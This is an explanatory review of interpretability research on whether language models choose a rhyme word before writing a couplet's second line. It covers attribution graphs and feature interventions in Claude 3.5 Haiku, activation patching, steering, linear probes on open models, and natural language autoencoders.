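# Testing whether language models choose a rhyme word before writing the line

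## The claim that models choose a rhyme in advance, and the tools for testing it

Large language models write one small piece of text at a time, predicting each piece from everything written so far. Rhyming verse is awkward for them because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, have used couplets to study whether a model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line or only when it reaches the end.

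The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model from October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which meets two constraints by rhyming with "grab it" and explaining why he grabbed the carrot.

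The model could arrive at the rhyme in two ways. Under *improvisation*, it writes "His hunger was like a starving" without having chosen an ending, then finds a last word that both fits and rhymes. Under *planning*, the network already represents "rabbit", perhaps along with one or two other candidates, before it writes "His", and the words in between lead up to it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports planning. The company's researchers had expected improvisation, with one path for sense and another for rhyme, meeting at the final word. That was a natural guess, since models learn by predicting the next word.

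The couplet alone cannot show whether the model chose the rhyme in advance. A carrot suggests a rabbit, and "like a starving" calls for an animal, so a model without any plan could have chosen the right word at the last moment. To tell which happened, we have to look at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to each word.

### What the network holds at the line break

A model reads and writes *tokens*: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for every token position and updates it in a series of layers; in Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the vector has 5,376 entries and there are 62 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a position from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons)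 then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that after layer $L$ the vector at position $i$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(L)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{m}_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{(0)}$ encodes the token itself and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. This running sum is the *residual stream*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

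At each position, attention can use information only from that position and earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The *newline token*, which ends the first line, is therefore an unusually good place to look for a plan. It comes after the *last word* of the first line, so attention can already have carried over the sound that the second line must match. It also comes before every word of the second line, so nothing found there can be a by-product of a half-written line. The network is predicting "His" at the newline, so a trace of "rabbit" there would appear six words early.

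The word after "starving" is the rhyme, so the network has to favour "rabbit" at that position whether it planned the rhyme or improvised it. Changing the activations there can therefore change the rhyme even if there was never a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) treats an effect right beside the rhyme word as compatible with improvisation and requires evidence for planning to come from an earlier position, which in Claude's case was the newline. A *planning site* is a token position where changing the activations changes the rhyme that comes several words later.

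The model could also get the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line instead of the newline, since attention can read that word directly when the model reaches "starving". A model that works this way doesn't need to store anything at the newline, and it might be improvising, looking up the sound only when it needs it. Much of the disagreement between the experiments depends on which of the two positions a given model uses.

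Models also differ in how they cut up the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, number the positions from the newline token, which is position 0. For a first line ending "sense of fright," and a second line starting with "and", the tokens fall like this:

| Model family | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | of | fright | comma + newline | and |
| Llama 3 | of | fright | comma + newline | and |
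| Gemma 3 | fright | comma | newline | and |

Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3, both open models, encode a comma and the line break after it as a single token, while Gemma 3 encodes them as two. The token before the one containing the newline is therefore the rhyme cue in Qwen and Llama but the comma in Gemma, so that position isn't equivalent across the three families. Gemma's comma is useful as a control position because it is right next to the cue and has no sound of its own.

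### Transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

Anthropic's finding did not come from reading the residual stream directly. On the view that motivated the work, a single MLP neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda took up a way round this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A *transcoder* is a second, much wider network that receives the same input as an MLP and learns to reproduce its output, while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero on any given text. For an MLP input $\mathbf{h}$ it computes

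$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{dec}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

and its training penalises both the error in $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ and the amount of activity in $\mathbf{z}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a *feature*, ideally standing for one concept. (Features can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a close relative that reconstructs the same activations it reads.) Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the words it makes more likely. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features for each layer of Qwen3. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), a feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features in total.

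A *replacement model* uses transcoder features in place of every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's, using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. With the largest CLT for a small 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50% of these prompts. To study a single prompt, the paper therefore uses a *local* replacement model, which adds back the CLT's exact error in reproducing the MLP output at every point and freezes the attention patterns at the original model's values. Its outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

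Freezing the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the network's normalisation steps also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so researchers can compute it exactly. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these effects. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the strength of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the weak ones and group features of similar meaning by hand. A graph traced back from "rabbit" is a candidate explanation of why the model wrote that word.

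The graph is only a candidate explanation. The error terms force the two networks' outputs to match exactly on the prompt, so the match is no evidence that the networks work alike. Ameisen and colleagues warn that equal outputs do not guarantee equal mechanisms, and Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test by intervening in Claude itself. Their main intervention on the rhyme, *suppress-and-inject*, suppresses the features for the expected rhyme word, adds a feature for another word, and lets the original network continue from there. This tests the original network, but the directions it changes still come from the transcoder, so it cannot target a plan for which the transcoder has no feature. Outside researchers also cannot repeat it on Claude, because Claude's weights are private. The tools that follow need no transcoder and work on any model with public weights.

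### Probes, patching and steering

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from activations. Ma and Rui's probes take the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer and one position and compute $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$, a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The correct answer is the rhyme word the model went on to write. If a probe does well on couplets it has not seen, the activations at that position contain information about the coming rhyme, but the network may not use it. For example, the newline may attend to the line's last word for reasons unrelated to rhyme, and its activations may encode the word's sound as a side effect. Ma and Rui therefore call a position "planning-compatible" when a probe can predict the rhyme much better there than elsewhere, and "causally active" only when changing the activations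 there changes the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found that a probe could often predict a model's later word from its activations, but swapping in activations from another prompt rarely produced that prompt's word. They had several models continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained a small nonlinear probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. In Llama 3 8B, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tried.

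That overwriting step is called *activation patching*. To test for rhyme, an experimenter runs the model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", copies the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first, and lets the model write the next line. If that line ends in "appear", the patched position carried rhyme information that the model used.

A null result is harder to interpret. If the cue is available at both the last word and the newline, replacing one copy leaves the other in place, so the rhyme may not change even though the network uses both. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyses idealised versions of this problem and identifies joint effects between two sites that patching one site at a time cannot detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching single components to find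 candidates, then patching many together to check that the proposed set accounts for the behaviour.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, build theirs from *rhyme families*, sets of words that all rhyme with one another, such as light, night and bright. To move a model from family $A$ to family $B$ they average the activations at a chosen layer and position over 85 first lines ending in each family, and take the scaled difference:

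$$\mathbf{s}_{A \to B} = m\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_B - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_A), \qquad m = 1.5$$

They add this vector at a single token and count how many second lines end in family $B$. A high count shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the network relies on it without steering. Steering at the first line's last word in effect makes "sick" look like "pain". A model that improvises, using that word only at the end of the second line, would then change its rhyme as readily as one that plans, so telling the two apart requires looking at the words in between.

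### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues split planning into two stages. *Forward planning* creates an early representation of some property of a later word, and *backward planning* uses that representation to generate the words leading up to the later word. They count planning as successful only if the early representation causes the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. Hanna and Ameisen include causation in the definition of forward planning itself. A model plans forward when a representation causes it to output a particular word or concept more than one token later, and it plans backward when the same representation causes it to write a context that suits that word. They count it as planning only if the model does both. Their causal definition of forward planning is safer for rhyme, because without it any cue a probe can read would count as a plan.

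One of their examples shows why backward planning needs its own test. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That is forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, and the model has done backward planning only if its representation of "Austin" helped produce "is". In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun still to come.

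In verse, the difference shows in the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B a first line ending in "a bird's wing", and it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the rhyme family of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The lines differ from the third word on, and "bathed in a golden" would be a strange way to lead into "sing".

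Experiments also differ in the kind of plan they test for. Maar and colleagues' main experiments steer models between whole families of rhymes, while Lindsey and colleagues report features for particular words such as "rabbit". A model could plan a rhyme sound without choosing a word in advance. It could carry the sound forward from the line break, use it to shape the line a little, and choose between "light" and "night" only at the last step.

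## The first experiment: changing planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the carrot line, and the model wrote the second line by taking the most likely token at every step. They then computed an attribution graph to trace how it produced the last word, "rabbit". An important part of the circuit was on the newline before the second line. If the model had been improvising, the important parts would all have been at the end of the line.

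### The graph behind "rabbit"

The path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active on that word activate others for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active on the newline and feed into features on "starving", at the end of the unfinished second line, that make the model more likely to output "rabbit". Other features in the graph promote words that contain the "ab" of "grab", so the rhyme draws on both words of "grab it".

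The graph also includes a feature late in the network that becomes active just before "rabbit" and makes that word less likely, although it makes the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence in its output, but they are unsure of the exact role.

A second graph, computed for the word "like" in the middle of the line, contains the same "rabbit" features. They promote a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". If this interpretation is right, the model already has "rabbit" as its target and picks a construction that can end in an animal, which would be backward planning.

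Lindsey and colleagues also treat the presence of two candidates as a sign of planning, because they think the model is weighing alternatives and not just predicting its own future output. The two candidates alone are weak evidence for this, since a network that was only forecasting its next line, and was unsure how the line would end, would also represent both words. Changing the candidates changes the line, which is stronger evidence.

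The graphs cannot supply that evidence because they come from the local replacement model, whose attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues explain that such a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. The graph for "rabbit" can show the rhyme information moving from "it" to the newline, but not why the newline attended to "it". For the tests that follow, the researchers intervened in Claude itself.

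### How the researchers changed the features

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder has a fixed output vector for every layer it writes to, and it contributes that vector multiplied by its current activation. To intervene, the researchers choose a new activation $a'_k$ for feature $k$ at the newline and add the difference to the original network's own MLP outputs:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{m}}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{m}^{(\ell)} + \sum_k (a'_k - a_k)\,\mathbf{w}_k^{(\ell)}$$

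Here $\mathbf{m}^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ at that position without intervention, $a_k$ is the feature's original activation, and $\mathbf{w}_k^{(\ell)}$ is the feature's output vector for that layer.

They suppress a feature by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the original value. In their demonstrations on a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues used a factor of −1. The change is $-2a_k\mathbf{w}_k^{(\ell)}$, which removes the feature's contribution and subtracts it once more. They inject a feature that is inactive at the newline by giving it a positive activation, which adds its output vector to the stream. The "green" feature came from a separate poem, where it played the same role as the "rabbit" feature does here. It responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings.

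Because a feature writes to many layers, the researchers must also choose the range of layers to change. Within that range, they hold each MLP output at its original value plus the intended change. This prevents a change in one layer from causing further changes in the next, which could count the same effect twice. The original network then computes the later layers as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call this method *constrained patching*.

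Within the chosen range, the method guarantees that an intervention's direct effects on other features match the graph, so this agreement doesn't test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider effects on the model's output the most important check. Most of the poetry results are effects on output, and the researchers had fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring these effects.

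The researchers measured the intervention's effect in two ways. In the simpler test, they kept the second line as Claude had written it and measured how the intervention changed the probability of the last token. In the other, they discarded that line and let the model write a new one with the change at the newline still in place, so every new token could attend back to it. They sampled 500 lines for each intervention to estimate how often each final word appeared. The standard error of each percentage is at most about two points, but this doesn't cover variation between first lines, since all of the samples continue the same one.

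Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed at their original values during interventions. This works while the words stay the same, but a newly sampled line has no earlier attention patterns to reuse, so the model presumably computed attention within that line afresh.

### The rewritten lines

With the second line held fixed, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed and replaced the features for planned words at the newline, and did the same with the features for rhyme sounds. Both interventions strongly affected the probability of the final token.

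When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model ended the resampled line with its other candidate, "habit". Maar and colleagues quote the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit", and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025), a later study of planning in language models, gives the same ending. The original line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so the intervention changed the line starting three words before the original rhyme, and the new word "powerful" suits "habit".

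This result also fits the prediction from the graph for "like" that the "rabbit" features promote a comparison, since suppressing them removed the comparison. Pure improvisation makes this hard to explain. If the model chose its rhyme only at the last word, suppressing the features should not have changed what it wrote after "was", unless they were doing something else on the newline, such as setting the topic.

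When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the rhyme and injected "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green", which Anthropic describes as sensible but no longer rhyming. The first line still ended in "grab it", and every position in the second line could still attend to those words. If the model had simply looked up the sound when it reached the end of the second line, it should have returned to a word like "habit". Instead, the injected word overrode the information still available from the first line.

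Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence of how the model normally writes a line than injecting "green" does. The injection shows that information placed at the newline can affect the end of the line and the words before it but, as with any steering, not that the model normally uses information this way. The "rabbit" features were already active, and the line changed when the researchers suppressed them. However, they did this by multiplying the features' activations by a negative number, which goes further than deleting the features and may push the network into a state it would not reach by itself.

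### The position sweep

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the same intervention at each token position to test whether the newline was special. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", promoted "green", and measured the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect. Later papers usually cite this result as Figure 13.

The most informative result is that adding the "green" feature near the end of the line had no effect. If the feature worked by directly raising the probability of the word "green", it should have had the most effect at the last token before the rhyme, but it had none there. This fits the graph, in which the word features on the newline are separate from the features that produce the word on "starving". When Jacopin repeated the sweep on small open models, the effective position was the last token of the prompt, not the newline, so those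 models do differ from Claude.

The sweep is a weaker test than it looks at positions other than the newline. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the planning features are active only on the newline, so there is no "rabbit" or "habit" activity to remove anywhere else. The comparison mostly shows that adding "green" or subtracting the absent words at those positions does not change the ending.

The newline may also be a general place for storing information. In other tasks, Lindsey and colleagues found important information on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. Features for harmful requests, for example, often became active on the newlines after a user's message. Evidence of planning therefore has to come from which information the newline holds and how the model uses it, not from the location alone.

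#### What the sweep did at the last word

Later accounts differ on the last word of the first line. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reads the sweep as showing an effect only at the newline. Maar and colleagues write that the original study did "not analyze activations on the last word of the first line". Ma and Rui cite the original study as evidence of a planning site "migrating to the newline", in contrast to open models that keep theirs at the last word.

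Going by the original paper's wording, Jacopin is right about the sweep. Lindsey and colleagues steered "at each index", which includes "it", and reported an effect only at the newline. Maar and colleagues' description is too strong, because the attribution graph starts from features on "it".

At "it", the sweep tested only features for the whole words "rabbit", "habit" and "green". It did not alter the features that are normally active on "it", or replace the activations there with those from a line ending in another sound. Those are the changes one would expect to affect the rhyme. The null result means that the researchers could not insert a plan for "green" at "it", but it doesn't rule out that the model uses information from that position.

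For the same reason, the sweep does not show that control over the rhyme moves from the last word, "it", to the newline. In the graph, rhyme information does pass from "it" to the newline, which agrees with Ma and Rui's description. But to show that control moves, an experiment would have to find a stage of processing where changing the last word works and a later stage where changing the newline works instead. The published sweep compares token positions, and the change works at only one of them.

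The experiment also does not rule out a second route, in which the model gets the rhyme sound at the end of the second line directly from the word "it" in the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model still found a rhyme, "habit". The sound could have come from the newline, where "habit" was already active, from the first line, or from both.

### Missing numbers and private weights

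Jacopin points out that the paper omits several things needed to repeat the experiment. It gives no steering strength for the poetry interventions and no baseline probabilities, and it presents its results in interactive figures instead of tables of numbers. The sweep also covers only one poem, so it doesn't show how often the newline would be the effective position across many poems.

The strength matters because a strong enough intervention can make a network do things it would not otherwise do. In an antonym experiment in the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues reported having to inject features at six times their activation in the prompt they came from, which they called unnatural. If "green" needed an intervention that strong, the result would be weaker evidence of how Claude normally writes verse. For this experiment, the missing number also makes the flat part of the sweep hard to judge,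 since a stronger intervention might have had an effect at other positions.

The missing baselines are a bigger problem for the changes in last-token probability than for the rewritten lines. Readers can't judge the size of a change in probability without knowing the starting value. But a couplet about grabbing a carrot is unlikely to end with "green", so a line that ends with it after the injection is hard to attribute to chance.

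Nobody outside Anthropic can fill these gaps by rerunning the experiment, because Claude's weights and the transcoder that supplied the features are both private. A group with access to the weights would still have to train its own transcoder. Maar and colleagues note that this takes days on an expensive GPU for one modestly sized model, and the new transcoder might not contain the same "rabbit" feature.

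### Injecting "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems

One couplet could be an exception, so Lindsey and colleagues also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they counted one line for each word in each poem, that is 35 of 50 lines, and the range from sampling uncertainty alone would be about 56% to 81%. Few of these poems would have ended in either word without the injection, so the effect is large even though they state no baseline.

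They printed lines for four of the poems as examples of success:

| First line | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
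| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

None of the new lines rhymes with its first line, but most of them lead up to their final word. The pages "hop and bounce" in a line that ends on "rabbit", and the meadow is "verdant" in one that ends on "green". The lines about the bot are less convincing, because "rabbit" and "green" fit grammatically but little else in those lines leads to them.

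One of the lines ends in "hare", so the injected feature evidently carries some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word itself. The animal comparisons in the middle of the lines might therefore appear only because the feature makes the model write about rabbits. But a change of topic alone would let the word appear anywhere in the line, and the injected word came last in about 70% of cases. That is easier to explain if the model uses the feature on the newline to choose the last word of the next line.

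The 70% measures how often Claude follows an inserted plan. There is less evidence about how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They also chose their case studies from prompts on which the method had worked. Across all the tasks they tried, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. They describe the published cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism occurs but not that it is common.

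"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" offers two explanations for the poems in which no feature for the rhyme word appears on the newline. The transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or the model may not always plan. The attribution graph would look the same in either case.

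## Reading the coming rhyme from the newline with linear probes

Linear probes don't depend on a transcoder's features, so they could detect a rhyme that an attribution graph would miss. Ma and Rui trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to test whether a model's activations at the newline already encode the rhyme it will write.

### How the probes work

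Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets with varied subjects and rhymes. They removed each couplet's second line and recorded the activations of the model under test while it wrote a replacement, always choosing the most likely token. The probes therefore had to predict the rhyme this model chose, not Claude's. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and kept 200 for validation.

Each probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at one layer $\ell$ and one token position. Ma and Rui trained separate probes across the layers at the last word of the first line, the newline and the tokens of the second line.

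Each probe gets two scores. Top-five accuracy is the share of couplets in which the word the model wrote is among the probe's five most likely. Rhyme accuracy also accepts other words with the right rhyme sound, according to the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. The dictionary misses some valid rhymes, so this score may be too low for some rhyme families. With 200 validation couplets, sampling error on either score is up to about seven percentage points in each direction.

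For Gemma 3 27B, $W$ has 262,208 rows and 5,376 columns, or about 1.4 billion weights, and the probe fits them to 1,000 examples. It could easily memorise those examples, so only its accuracy on the validation couplets is informative. Training also only lowers the probability of words that end none of the training lines. When a validation line ends in such a word, the probe will almost certainly leave it out of the top five, but it can still get the rhyme right by predicting a word from the same rhyme family that does end a training line.

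### The control on ordinary text

The rhyme comes on average eight tokens after the newline. To see how well a probe predicts at that distance when no rhyme is expected, Ma and Rui took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They had the largest model of each family continue the passages and trained probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew. At eight tokens, probes in every layer of all three models did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, and far worse than the newline probes on couplets.

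The control shows that a probe generally can't predict from these models' activations what they will write eight tokens later. But it isn't a close match for the couplets, because the first line of a couplet gives a strong clue to the rhyme word. Someone who saw only "fright" could guess "night" or "light" without looking inside the model. A stricter baseline would predict the rhyme from the last word of the first line alone, and the probe would have to beat it.

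Prose passages that end in the same words, followed by a line break, would be another useful control. If a probe could read "-ight" from those newlines just as well, the network would be storing the sound even when it had no rhyme to write.

### The gap between the newline and the next token

Ma and Rui's more informative comparison is between a probe at the newline and one at the first token of the second line. Both probes predict the same words, so common endings such as "night" help both. The later token can attend to everything the newline could, so if the network simply accumulated information as it read, the later probe should do about as well. In the largest model of each family, however, the probes did much better at the first line's last word and the newline than anywhere in the second line.

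For each model, Ma and Rui reported the largest gap at any layer:

$$G = \max_{\ell}\,\left(A_{\ell,0} - A_{\ell,1}\right)$$

where $A_{\ell,0}$ is the probe's accuracy at the newline and $A_{\ell,1}$ its accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3 the gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, and the 95% interval was above zero at every size. In Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B and Llama 3 from 1B to 8B, the intervals included zero. The largest models in those two families, at 32B and 70B, had gaps clearly above zero. Ma and Rui conclude that readable information about the rhyme emerges at the newline as models grow.

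The trend is probably real, but the small gaps are less certain than they look. Picking the best of dozens of layers favours those where chance widened the gap, and larger models have more layers to choose from. The intervals don't correct for this, though they are also wider than necessary because Ma and Rui did not store which couplets each probe got right and so could not pair the results. Two independent scores on 200 couplets can differ by almost 0.10 through chance, so selection could account for a good part of the 0.11 gap in Gemma 3 1B, but not for the gap of 0.38.

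The gap between the probe scores at the newline and at the next token measures where information about the rhyme is concentrated, not how much the model plans. It grows if the newline probe gets better or the next-token probe gets worse. A low score at the next token doesn't mean the network has lost that information, since every later position can still attend to the newline.

### Why a readable rhyme need not be a plan

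Ma and Rui themselves raise the simplest alternative to planning, which is that the newline has merely copied the sound of the last word. Copying could also explain the growth with model size, if larger ones gather more information about a line at the break that ends it. Their patching experiments make the objection hard to dismiss, because swapping the newline's activations strongly redirected the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B.

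The probe may also exploit regularities in the data. Claude wrote all the first lines, and some subjects may tend to occur with particular endings. The probe could then predict "pain" from a line about loss without detecting any plan. The validation couplets come from the same source, so this shortcut would work on them too. Couplets by human poets would be a better test.

Inferring a plan from a successful prediction has a more basic problem. The models always took the most likely token, so the prompt determined the whole second line. Some function of the prompt therefore predicts the rhyme perfectly even if the model improvises, since running the model is itself such a function. Ma and Rui add that a linear function of a single vector can often predict the rhyme. This shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it.

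Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, accept the inference that Ma and Rui reject. They train small nonlinear probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt and try to predict properties of the whole response. If the predictions are better than trivial, they conclude that the model exhibits "response planning". They tested six properties:

- the length of the response
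- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that appears in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, given after an explanation
- whether an answer will be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement will match the facts

The probes beat chance on all the classification tasks, in both base and fine-tuned models from four families. They also stayed above chance when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, so they had not just learned patterns specific to one set of prompts.

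The fifth property shows why it is wrong to call all of this planning. A probe can predict that a model will get a medical question wrong, but the model hardly planned the error. More likely, the activations reflect the question's difficulty. Length has a similar explanation, since a request for a detailed essay is enough to predict a long response. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations they found influence what the model writes.

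Dong and colleagues also found that probe accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpreted this as planning, then local writing, then refinement. However, they applied probes trained on the prompt to positions in the response, where the same information may take another form, and this could explain the fall. Ma and Rui found a similar drop after the newline, but it needs a different explanation because they trained a new probe for each position.

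Hanna and Ameisen object to the inference in principle. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. They also point to earlier work in which probes recovered information that a network did not use.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated Dong and colleagues' experiment with story animals. The probe did well, but patching rarely made the model write the other prompt's animal. They also counted changes to any other animal, but even these occurred in under 30% of cases. The model usually wrote the same animal as before.

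The words before the animal showed no sign of backward planning either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, but "small, curious" would describe a squirrel just as well. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan made of several features might need a broader intervention, and Llama 3 8B responded more than the other models. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere in the prompt.

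### Telling a chosen word from a rhyme sound

Even if the network uses what the probe reads, it may have stored only a sound. The probability that a probe gives to a word $w$ in rhyme family $F$ splits into two factors:

$$p(w \mid \mathbf{h}) = p(F \mid \mathbf{h}) \; p(w \mid F, \mathbf{h})$$

The first factor measures how well the activations identify the family, and the second measures how well they identify the word within it. Copying the sound of "fright" to the newline helps only with the first. A probe that identified only the family could still do well on top-five accuracy by listing common endings such as "night", "light", "sight", "bright" and "flight", and rhyme accuracy doesn't test the choice of word at all.

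Ma and Rui also scored the probe's single best guess and found the same pattern, with lower scores. This test is harder, but a probe can still benefit from guessing common words. If a model ends most of its "-ight" couplets with "night", a probe that always guesses "night" for them will often be right. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature for "-ight" words that is also active at the newline. This feature looks more like a representation of the rhyme sound than of a chosen word.

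To show that the newline holds a particular word, a probe would have to predict that word better than a baseline that uses only each word's frequency within its rhyme family, $p(w \mid F)$. One test is to collect many first lines that end in "fright", some of which lead the model to write "night" and others "light". The rhyme sound is the same, so a probe that tells them apart must be using something else. That might be the subject of the line, so the probe would also have to beat a classifier trained only on the text. Ma and Rui's 1,000 training couplets are probably too few for this, since they cover many rhyme families and include only a few examples of most words.

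Sampling the second line repeatedly is a simpler test. The activations at the newline are the same every time a model reads the same first line, so if it ends the second line with "night" in half of its samples and "light" in the other half, it had not chosen one word at the newline. At most, it represented both as candidates, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done with "rabbit" and "habit".

### Translating the newline into text

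A probe can give only the kind of answer its designer chose. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead writes a description of an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* takes an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a text $z$. The *reconstructor* reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared error

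$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Nothing in this objective requires $z$ to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the newline after "grab it", the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and included possible endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit". It also contained "habit", the other candidate Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku.

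Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents this as Claude planning possible rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say more cautiously that the text suggests a plan, which they then test. Their caution is justified because the verbaliser is itself a capable language model. It could perhaps infer "rabbit" from an activation that encoded only a couplet, a carrot and the sound of "grab it". They acknowledge that it can infer things the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training and remembered the ending.

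The text also contained errors, including a line about "my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of checkable errors stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as the texts became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in an NLA for Qwen3 8B by adding a short final training phase in which another model rewarded claims that were true of the text and penalised false ones. This helps with invented details such as the jacket, but a claim about what a model intends can't be checked against the prompt.

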